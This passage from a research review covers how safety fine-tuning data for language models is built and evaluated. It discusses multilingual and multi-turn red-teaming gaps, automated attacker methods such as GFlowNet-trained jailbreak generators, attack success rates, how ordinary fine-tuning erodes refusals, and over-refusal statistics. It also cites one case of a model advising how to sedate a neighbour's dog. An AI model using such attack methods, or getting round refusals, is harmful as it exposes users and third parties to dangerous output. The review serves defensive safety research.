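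Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested whether a current model behaves less safely outside English. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave no unsafe responses to 75 HarmBench prompts in English, but gave 35 (9.3 percent) to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0013), although the test treats the 375 prompts as independent when they are five translations of the same 75. Prompts that came with supporting text made up a third of the set but produced 24 of the 35 unsafe responses. Because a program translated the prompts, a small classifier judged the responses, and no native speaker checked either, the experiment is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

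Gaikwad argues that searching an English list of harms more thoroughly will not reveal what the list omits, and compares this to drug testing. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early trials, so even careful trials could not show how the drugs affected them.

Most red-team data also consist of single messages. Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked only with single-turn prompts. In the audit by Onuoha and colleagues, all the multi-turn conversations in Hausa and Swahili came from one synthetic, machine-translated source. This gap may already matter. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski in which newer commercial models mostly resisted translated single-turn attacks. In multi-turn attacks, they gave harmful responses 42 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the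 model and language.

Multi-turn data are harder to produce because each message depends on the reply before it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, had an attacking model hold conversations of up to five exchanges with the model being made safer. They started with 2,073 harmful goals and 3,000 harmless prompts, and used 600 of the goals and 1,000 of the prompts in each of three rounds of training. To judge a reply in the middle of a conversation, they generated an alternative, continued both versions to the end, and compared the final scores for safety and helpfulness. This gives a low score to an innocent-looking reply that later leads to harm, which the common shortcut of training on the last turn alone would miss.

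Conversations collected this way cover the paths one attacker takes with one target. A different target would reply differently, and the attacker would then send different messages, so the data may transfer less well to other targets than single prompts do.

Red teams lack expertise in specialist harms. None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming. One said that it takes a professional to judge an answer about poison gas, since incorrect instructions may be harmless. Kong makes a similar point about child safety, where specialized regulations and practitioners' experience shape what counts as a risk.

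Agents that use tools can do harm without writing anything offensive. Onuoha and colleagues found one Swahili resource that tests for this, with 156 tasks that check whether an agent commits fraud or leaks sensitive information. It covers none of the harms in their table, so a claim that a model passed safety tests in Swahili is unclear unless it names the tests. They were not looking for tool-use data, so their audit is not evidence of how rare such data are, but Anthropic's safety data for Claude 4 also lacked tool use.

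### Measuring prompt coverage

The simplest measure of prompt coverage is a count of categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, counts how many of six threat categories a red team reaches. But a category with one prompt counts as much as a category with a thousand. Wu and colleagues instead sorted prompts into 100 categories and calculated the entropy

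$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of prompts in category $i$. A dataset with entropy $H$ is as evenly spread as one with $2^H$ equally common categories. Their own dataset has an entropy of 6.21, equivalent to 74 such categories. The six older datasets range from 5.08 to 5.56, or 34 to 47 categories. Neither measure can detect a harm for which nobody made a category.

Embedding diversity needs no categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *AutoRed* defines diversity as

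$$D=1-\text{average cosine similarity between pairs of prompts},$$

so a set of identical prompts scores 0 and a set of unrelated ones scores close to 1. A high score does not guarantee a wide range of harms, however. *Active Attacks* (2025) describes methods whose prompts were far apart by this measure but still concentrated in a few harm categories. Length also affects the result. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured an average distance of 0.24 to 0.26 between short prompts for the same harmful behavior, but 0.20 to 0.21 between long ones. A red team could raise its diversity score simply by writing shorter prompts.

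Statisticians have a way to estimate what a sample has missed. Suppose a red team finds 2,000 prompts that obtain a harmful response and sorts them into kinds, and 300 of them are the only example of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next find will be of an unseen kind is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{300}{2{,}000}=15\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ is the number of finds. The reasoning is that if any one of those 300 finds had come last, it would have been new. About 15 percent of the red team's own distribution is therefore unseen, and the team can expect a new kind after about seven more finds. *STADS* (2018) applies the same estimate to software testing, where a program generates large numbers of inputs to look for bugs.

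A standard error bound, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates, gives a margin of about 11 percentage points for 2,000 finds at 95 percent confidence, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 26 percent. With 20,000 finds, the margin would be about 4 points. The bound assumes that finds are independent, but a person who succeeds with one prompt usually tries similar ones next, which produces repeats and tends to make the estimate too low.

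The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that treating paraphrases as separate kinds inflates the number of kinds seen once. If 100 of the 300 are rewordings of more common finds, the estimate falls to 10 percent. It falls to zero if the team sorts everything into 14 broad categories, each with many examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to kinds that have some examples but fewer than a chosen minimum, which is useful if a model needs several examples to learn from.

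Even a precise estimate is of little use for predicting what other attackers will do, because it only predicts what the same red team would find next by working in the same way. A team that writes only in English could reduce its unseen share to 1 percent and still have no prompts like those an attacker would write in Hausa. Falling discovery rates are ambiguous for the same reason. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's red teamers at first found 1.8 prompts per person per hour that drew a prohibited response from the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.45 after several rounds of testing and training. The model had probably become safer, but the testers may also have been running out of ideas.

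Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, compared attackers directly. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to refuse one method's prompts and then attacked it with another's. Rainbow Teaming, from 2024, varies prompts across a fixed grid of styles and topics. GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet train a model to write varied attacks. The percentages of attacks that succeeded were:

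| Attacks from | Original model | Trained on Rainbow Teaming prompts | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8 | 64.1 | 0.03 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6 | 83.2 | 0.8 |

A developer who tested the second model with more Rainbow Teaming prompts would conclude that the problem was nearly solved, although another method still succeeded five out of six times. The very low figures in the last column should be read with some caution because every harmful prompt in the training data had the same kind of stock refusal, and the table does not measure over-refusal.

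### Generating prompts for diversity

Training a model to write successful attacks usually makes its prompts more alike, because it gets the most reward by repeating whatever works. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 92 percent of the time, but its 1,024 prompts contained only about three distinct attacks.

Tava tracked this narrowing by training an attacking model and a defending model against each other in three runs. By the final check, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 58 to 85 percent of 26 test behaviors, up from 4 percent or less, but its prompts for each behavior had become 37 to 39 percent less varied. Longer prompts accounted for part of this drop, though variety still fell by 28 to 32 percent among prompts of similar length. One broad kind of attack grew from 14 to 63 percent of the successes during training,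 so a defender that learns from such data sees many examples of a few attacks.

Three methods from 2024 addressed the problem by organizing the variety of prompts in advance. WildTeaming collected tactics from real users' jailbreak attempts and combined them in new ways. Rainbow Teaming searched for a strong prompt for each cell in a grid of harms and attack styles, and SAGE-RT expanded a detailed taxonomy of harms into prompts on many topics. A grid or taxonomy spreads effort evenly across its categories, but it misses any harm or style that its designers left out.

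Newer methods build variety into the attacker's training. A GFlowNet learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If one attack has a reward of 0.9 and ten others have 0.6 each, an attacker that maximizes reward will write only the first, while a GFlowNet will write it 13 percent of the time and divide the rest among the others. The original version must estimate the total reward of all possible prompts, which makes training unstable. Stable-GFlowNet compares pairs of prompts instead, so the total cancels out. It found 134 distinct attacks in 1,024 prompts, compared with 18 for the original.

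Other methods reward variety or keep changing the target. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), an attacker trained with both a penalty for repetition and repeated rounds against an updated target had a diversity score of 0.588. The score fell to 0.514 without the penalty and to 0.156 without the repeated rounds. Updating the target is not enough on its own, since Tava's defender also kept learning and the attacks still narrowed. Rewarding variety is not always reliable either. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a diversity term helped overall but made training collapse when added to the best configuration.

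### Whether variety costs quality

Varied prompts are of little use if most don't elicit anything harmful. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, the attacker Jailbreak-R1 found 75 distinct attacks, far more than ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 7 percent of its prompts worked. Stable-GFlowNet did well on both variety and success rate, so the trade-off is not inevitable. When its only reward was a classifier's toxicity score, it eventually produced gibberish that the classifier scored as mildly toxic, and it found no successful attacks. Adding a minimum standard of fluency raised the number of distinct attacks to 108, before a further improvement to the method.

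Diversity can increase while coverage falls. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) describes an attacker that, when fine-tuned on a larger set, produced more diverse prompts but succeeded less often and covered less of the target's policies.

To find out whether variety itself makes a model safer, researchers have to hold the amount of data constant. Wu and colleagues did this for wording by training Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of 3,000 examples: a varied set, a set of similar-sounding prompts, and a set rewritten in simpler vocabulary. For disguises, they took the same requests and applied either a single method throughout or a mixture of methods. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the attack success rates were:

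| What changed | No safety tuning | Less varied sets | More varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 27% | 19% and 19% | 12% |
| Disguise | 37% | 24% and 20% | 10% |

They also compared training on two categories of harm with training on all 14. Training on two gave slightly better protection in those categories and worse protection in the others, as one would expect if the broader set spread the same number of examples over more categories.

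These are the clearest results in favor of variety, but the sets also differed in other ways. Rewriting a prompt in simpler words may weaken it. In the mixed set, a disguised prompt replaced the original only if it had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, so those prompts were selected for difficulty. The mixed set also included the disguise used in one of the benchmarks. On that benchmark, a model trained on a single different disguise failed 49 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the untuned model. Much of the advantage of variety may therefore come from including the attacks that appear in the test.

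Two other studies provide similar evidence. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on its own harmful responses as examples of what to avoid. Attack success fell from 75 percent to 24 percent with the most varied responses, and to 36 and 41 percent with less varied ones. The experiment varied the responses rather than the prompts, so it is only indirect evidence that prompt coverage helps. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that a quarter to a half of the available attack prompts usually gave about the same safety as all of them. Once a developer has a reasonable number of examples of one kind of attack, adding a prompt of a different kind probably helps more than adding another of the same kind.

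## How the quality of the training responses changes behavior

Much of the enthusiasm for small, carefully written training sets goes back to *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and replies, with no preference tuning. They took 750 examples from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200, and drew the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the replies all had the style of a helpful assistant. Human raters found the model's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons. They also tended to prefer the model's replies to those of a same-sized model trained on 52,000 examples.

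Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style or format to use. If refusal is also a style, a few examples should be enough to teach it.

LIMA's training set had 13 safety examples, each pairing a somewhat harmful prompt with a careful reply that declined all or part of the request and explained why. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. With so few malicious prompts, the true rate of safe responses to them could be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent. The model could refuse harmful requests but did not always recognize them, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the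 food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended a sedating antihistamine and explained how to give it.

Zhou and colleagues also trained smaller models to find out which properties of the data mattered. Filtering Stack Exchange replies for quality raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale. Models trained on varied Stack Exchange prompts did better than those trained on wikiHow prompts, which all ask how to do something. Using up to 16 times as much data brought no improvement. None of these experiments measured safety.

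Later researchers have questioned the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's examples with one trained on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA-trained model got many math answers wrong, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its answers. Some of the apparent success of stylistic training may therefore come from judges that reward style.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the hypothesis a precise form. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model $\theta$, as

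$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_P\{\,\text{length of } P : P \text{ scores at least } \delta \text{ on } T \text{ using } \theta\,\},$$

where the program $P$ includes any training examples, new weights or instructions it needs. The hypothesis then says that a pretrained model makes many complex tasks achievable with short programs. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong results on some tasks. But models with only pretraining typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude.

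Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test refusals, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals in a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. This supports the hypothesis for the act of refusing itself. But the score in the definition above is an average over a fixed distribution of inputs, so, like the coverage theorems, it does not account for attackers who choose their own prompts.

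### Selecting 1,000 safety examples

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, applied the small-data approach to safety in reasoning models. They built their dataset in four steps:

1. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources. People had written some of these, and models or templates had produced others. Removing near-duplicates left 40,961.
2. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, each with a written policy. DeepSeek-R1 received each request with the matching policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer.
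3. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant policy rules, and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples, about 6 percent, scored 10 on all three.
4. The researchers then removed examples from overrepresented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

The last step was to repeatedly remove the example with the highest value of $p_s \times p_c$, where $p_s$ is the share of the current dataset that comes from the example's source and $p_c$ is the share that belongs to its category. If a source supplies 30 percent of the examples and a category 20 percent, an example in both has a value of 0.06. The rule protects any example whose source or category has a below-average share.

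Training on STAR-1 made five reasoning models much safer, with little average loss of reasoning ability. The table gives the percentage of safe replies on four benchmarks and the average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks:

| Model size | Safe replies, before | Safe replies, after | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
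| 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1 with a set 40 times as large. *SafeChain* (2025) describes how its creators took 50,000 prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak and had a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five replies safe, and then chose one reply at random. This produced 40,000 examples. Wang and colleagues also assembled a second set of 1,000 examples from their own data, with an average score of 7.7 instead of 10. Averaged over the 1.5B and 7B models, the results were:

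| Training data | Safe replies | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 52.3% |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.6% | 51.0% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| STAR-1, medium scores | 80.0% | 49.7% |
| STAR-1, top scores | 91.8% | 50.2% |

STAR-1 selects for diversity as well as quality, so its comparison with SafeChain doesn't show that quality matters more than coverage. STAR-1's prompts come from 18 sources and SafeChain's from one. STAR-1's prompts are also all harmful, while 55 percent of SafeChain's are benign, so a random 1,000 SafeChain examples contain only about 450 harmful prompts. SafeChain's filter may have removed some of the most useful harmful prompts. SafeChain started with 12,500 prompts of each type and kept 11,056 of each benign type, but only 8,591 plain harmful prompts and 9,297 disguised ones. Adding 39,000 more SafeChain examples to the 1,000 gained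 only about 4 points.

The safety benchmarks also favor STAR-1 because they do not penalize unnecessary refusals. Two models trained on STAR-1 answered only 68.9 percent of benign XSTest prompts on average. When Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless variants of the harmful requests, that figure rose to 78.1 percent, while safe replies fell from 94.0 to 90.3 percent.

The 12-point gap between the top-scoring and medium-scoring sets is better evidence that response quality affects behavior, because the same model wrote both sets of replies under the same policies. But the prompts also differ between the sets, which may explain some of the gap.

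### What makes a reply poor

A reply can get a low score for several reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which one applies. The reply may make the wrong decision, such as giving bomb-making instructions or refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon. It may make the right decision but use a stock phrase that appears in thousands of other replies. It may give no reasons, so the model has to infer which part of the prompt called for a refusal. Or it may be correct and well argued, but written in a style unlike that of the model being trained.

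Of these defects, the theory of offline reinforcement learning deals most directly with wrong labels, which raise the concentrability coefficient. The experiments in this section isolate stock phrasing and missing reasons, and some come close to isolating a foreign style. None isolates wrong labels, because none changes only the decision to refuse.

### Stock phrases and reasons

Kim and Kim's comparison of replies with and without a stock refusal was part of a larger experiment on the same 256 harmful prompts. A language model first rewrote every reply as a brief refusal followed by at least two sentences of reasons. It then produced versions that moved, removed or replaced the refusal, or made the reasons more specific, changing as little else as possible.

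For Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows how often the trained model complied with benign prompts that sound dangerous (XSTest and OKTest) and with harmful ones (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct), in percent:

| Training replies | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
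| Stock refusal only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons that name the request | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

The thank-you phrase contains no refusal but did almost as much damage as one, so the problem seems to be largely the fixed opening, which the model learns to associate with alarming words in the prompt. After training on refusals with reasons, the model's first token was almost completely predictable on harmful prompts (an entropy of 0.04, compared with 1.11 after training on reasons alone). It was also unusually predictable on benign prompts that sounded dangerous.

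Kim and Kim tested this explanation by adding the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 training replies whose prompts contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with benign prompts containing it fell from 88 to 72 percent, while compliance with benign prompts about drugs or killing hardly changed. However, compliance with benign prompts containing "money" fell whichever word the researchers chose.

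The advantage of reasons does not come from longer replies. When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as a stock refusal, the model still complied with 74 percent of the XSTest prompts. Using reasons alone also didn't make the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. On four jailbreak benchmarks, average harmful compliance was 20 percent with reasons alone and 21 percent with a refusal and reasons.

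Increasing the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 widened the gap. Llama's compliance on XSTest was:

| Training replies | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 32% | 24% | 16% |
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 37% | 36% | 35% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% | 71% | 70% |

Because the 1,024 general examples stayed the same, the safety examples' share of the training set grew from a fifth to two thirds. That shift could explain some of the decline with stock refusals, but results with reasons alone barely changed despite the same shift. Adding examples can therefore make over-refusal worse if the replies are poor. When Llama trained on reasons alone, more examples also reduced its compliance with MaliciousInstruct from 6 percent to zero. For Mistral-7B, the figure rose from 6 to 12 percent at 512 examples and then fell to 4 percent.

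### Replies in a foreign style

For a reasoning model, the training response can also include the reasons in the text before the answer. Wang and colleagues deleted this reasoning from the STAR-1 training data and kept the prompts and final answers. The average share of safe replies fell from 92.7 to 74.3 percent across three reasoning models, but rose from 93.1 to 96.7 percent across three ordinary instruction-tuned models. Including the reasoning therefore helped only the models that already reasoned before answering.

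A mismatch in style can also damage other abilities. SafeChain compared training reasoning models on its own dataset, which contains a reasoning model's replies, with training them on short GPT-3.5 replies to the same prompts. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, a 7B model gave safe replies to 36.4 percent of harmful prompts before training, 53.4 percent after training on the SafeChain dataset, and 95.2 percent after training on the GPT-3.5 replies. But training on the GPT-3.5 replies lowered its score on a coding benchmark from 39.3 to 14.5 percent, while training on the SafeChain dataset left it unchanged.

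GPT-3.5's replies contain no reasoning, so their strong safety result seems to conflict with the STAR-1 ablation. Perhaps 40,000 short replies taught the model to skip its reasoning, while 1,000 were too few to do so. Skipping reasoning can make these models safer. When the researchers forced the untrained 7B model to leave its reasoning empty, it gave safe replies to 99.7 percent of the same prompts.

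The SFT loss may explain why training on responses in a style unlike the model's own has drawbacks. A target token to which the model being trained gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. If another model wrote the response, many of the unlikely tokens reflect phrasing unrelated to safety, but training still changes the model to reproduce them.

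Two recent papers suggest that safety data can weaken a model's reasoning when it differs from what the model itself would write. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training models on safety data from a model of similar size but a different family sometimes improved safety but consistently weakened reasoning, by 22.6 points in one case. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports that models lost more reasoning ability the further the data was from their own style. Compared with ordinary SFT, rewriting existing replies in that style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent for one dataset and 21.2 percent for another, without reducing safety.

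A developer can also let the model write its own training replies. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the model, given extra safety instructions, to guide the trained model token by token. With the same amount of data, this method balanced safety and reasoning better than learning from another model did, and small models gained the most.

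Training responses written by a weak model can harm the model trained on them, even when the style matches. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a 14B model lost about half of its general usefulness after training on safety reasoning from a 1.5B teacher. But larger teachers did not always produce safer students, so a developer cannot choose a teacher by size alone.

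### Flaws that a model judge misses

People rarely read every reply in these datasets. STAR-1 used GPT-4o to select its examples, and SafeChain used Llama Guard. If the judge model cannot detect a flaw, filtering may remove other bad replies and increase the share of the remaining replies that have it.

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, collected replies from DeepSeek-R1, and kept those that the safety classifier ReasoningShield rated safe. Training on 1,000 of these replies plus 100 benign examples only reduced one 7B model's failure rate against PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, from 66 to 54 percent.

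Many of the approved replies contained what Zhang and colleagues call "weak vacillation". Their reasoning rejected the harmful request but wavered over a harmless-looking part of the disguise, such as whether to play the character in the prompt. The final answer was still a refusal, so the classifier was unlikely to reject it. Filtering reduced most other flaws but raised the share of replies with weak vacillation from 33 to 66 percent.

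To test whether the flawed replies mattered, the researchers trained the 7B model on three sets of 250 examples. Removing every flawed reply except those with weak vacillation gave no improvement over the filtered data. Removing those as well cut the attack success rate from 45 to 21 percent. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to find the flaws, but the test does not require o3 to be right about every reply, because removing the replies it flagged should not have helped so much if its labels were meaningless.

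Zhang and colleagues then tried to prevent the flaw by instructing DeepSeek-R1 to refuse harmful requests immediately, whatever the fictional framing. They also tested shorter reasoning, reasoning that followed a fixed list of harm categories, and a stock refusal with no reasoning. Averaged over four models, the results were:

| Replies in the training data | Attack success | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
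|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, default | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, instructed to refuse at once | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| Short reasoning | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| Reasoning from a fixed list | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| Stock refusal, no reasoning | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

Short and formulaic reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning, so STAR-1's firm conclusions may explain its success more than the length of its reasoning does. The safety gains came with more over-refusal, and the attack tests used only 50 harmful questions.

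Judges can also distort the measured results. Kim and Kim had people label 550 replies to benign prompts, and the annotators counted 74 percent of the XSTest replies as genuine help. A model judge with strict instructions counted 71 percent, but the same judge with the looser instructions used for harmful prompts counted 81 percent, because it accepted vague or evasive replies as help. When Kim and Kim replaced the judge with GPT-5.1, training on reasons alone still produced far fewer false refusals. The new judge also classified 2 percent of MaliciousInstruct replies as harmful compliance, compared with 6 percent under the first judge, so some of the apparent loss of safety from dropping the refusal may have come from the first judge.

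Wang and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by using GPT-4o to select examples and Llama Guard to test the trained models. The gain from training on high-scoring examples therefore cannot come simply from GPT-4o rating the same style highly in both steps, though the two models may make some of the same errors.

Discarding every reply that a judge finds flawed can remove most of a dataset. Zhang and colleagues calculated that doing so would have left only 6.6 percent of their data.

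## How much safety data to mix in, and benign requests that look harmful

Developers mix refusals with general instructions in the training set, and they or their customers often train the finished model again on an ordinary task, such as solving math problems or translating documents. That later training can make the model stop refusing harmful requests, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Adding safety examples can restore the refusals, but too many, or the wrong ones, make the model refuse requests it should answer.

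### Why ordinary fine-tuning erodes refusals

If a company fine-tunes a model on math problems, the SFT loss does not penalize a change in how the model responds to a request for poison. The model keeps refusing such requests only if the new training happens not to change that behavior.

Often they do not survive. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave two small chat models extra safety training until they complied with none of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. They then trained these models, along with the original versions, on examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The Alpaca examples contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

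| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 |

Forty times as many safety examples beforehand gave Llama some protection and Qwen very little.

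The fine-tuning was fairly aggressive, updating every weight over five passes through the data. After 100 examples, the Llama model with 256 safety examples also dropped from 66.5 to 52.5 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the same model's attack success rate was 24.5 percent after 100 examples but reached 58.8 percent after 5,000. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataRx* that a tenfold higher learning rate usually improved accuracy on the new task and did more damage to safety. A customer who tunes only for accuracy may therefore choose the more harmful setting.

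One explanation for the damage is that a few unusual examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful data would. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data. This reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The attack success rate of the model with 256 safety examples still rose to 54.2 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for random examples.

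Guo and colleagues argue instead that the model still recognizes harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the last step of turning that recognition into a refusal. Inside the fine-tuned Llama model, the signal for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and became stronger. Starting replies with "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent without any training. This result is suggestive, but almost any model is likely to continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal. A stronger test would check whether the model still answers harmless questions after the same opening.

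They also copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of refusal words' lead over compliant words. But the final layer feeds directly into the choice of the first word, so this would probably have worked wherever in the model the damage was.

Whatever the mechanism, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady, but those benchmarks do not measure over-refusal.

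### Choosing safety examples by category and behavior

The idea of mixing in a little safety data goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They knew of no open dataset of suitable refusals, so they took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-team data, had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, and reviewed them by hand. They then trained three base models on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples. A few hundred safety examples, about 3 percent of the data, made the models' replies much less harmful without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions such as "How can I kill weeds?"

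Bianchi and colleagues chose their examples at random. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked whether a better choice would allow a smaller number. They used a classifier to sort the same pool of safety data into four types:

- refusals of harmful requests
- safe answers to harmful requests
- refusals of harmless requests
- answers to harmless requests

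In an experiment that added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most. The pool of examples included some flawed ones. In one, the reply to a request to research Kentucky's laws on store robbery was a warning that robbery is a crime.

In behavior-aware sampling, a language model first labels each example with one or more categories of harm. A classifier then removes everything except refusals of harmful requests, and the developer draws the same number of examples from each category. In a variant, the developer takes the most typical examples of each category, those whose embeddings are closest to the category's average.

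Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a selection of safety examples. Without any safety examples, about 58 percent of the attacks in SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark, succeeded. With them, the percentages were:

| Selection | 50 examples | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.7 | 38.7 | 27.4 | 14.4 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Equal numbers per category | 49.5 | 37.1 | 23.4 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
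| Equal numbers, refusals only | 46.9 | 31.4 | 20.4 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Most typical refusals | 46.3 | 27.3 | 21.2 | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.7 |

Both coverage and quality helped. Balancing the categories improved on random selection at every size shown, and removing unsuitable replies usually added a larger gain. But careful selection saved only a modest amount of data. By interpolation, 100 balanced refusals did about as well as 130 random examples, and 150 did about as well as 200. By 1,000 examples, the difference was within the margin of error.

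Selecting safety examples is therefore worthwhile if they are expensive or if adding more would cause harm. Adding more did cause harm here, because the models refused more of the safe prompts in XSTest as safety examples were added.

### Choosing examples that the model gets wrong

Behavior-aware sampling selects examples without checking what the model already does. If a model already refuses a request, another example of refusing it may teach it very little. Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompts from Aegis, an open safety dataset. They separated the prompts that a model already refused from those it answered unsafely. Every prompt had the same stock refusal as its target reply, so any difference in results must come from the prompts. On all three models they tested, training on the prompts that the model had answered unsafely led to fewer successful attacks than training on those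 it had already refused.

DataRx replaces this yes-or-no division with a score. It begins with 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 paired with harmful answers, spread over 20 categories. At each layer $l$ of the model, it averages the internal representations of the refusals to get a center $C_r^l$, and those of the harmful answers to get a center $C_c^l$. For any prompt $x$ and reply $y$ with the representation $h^l(x,y)$, the refusal score at that layer is

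$$s^l(x,y)=\cos\left(h^l(x,y),\,C_r^l\right)-\cos\left(h^l(x,y),\,C_c^l\right),$$

which is higher if the pair looks more like a refusal than like compliance. The method then has the model write its own reply, $y_{\text{model}}$, to each candidate prompt and compares it with the reply in the dataset, $y_{\text{data}}$:

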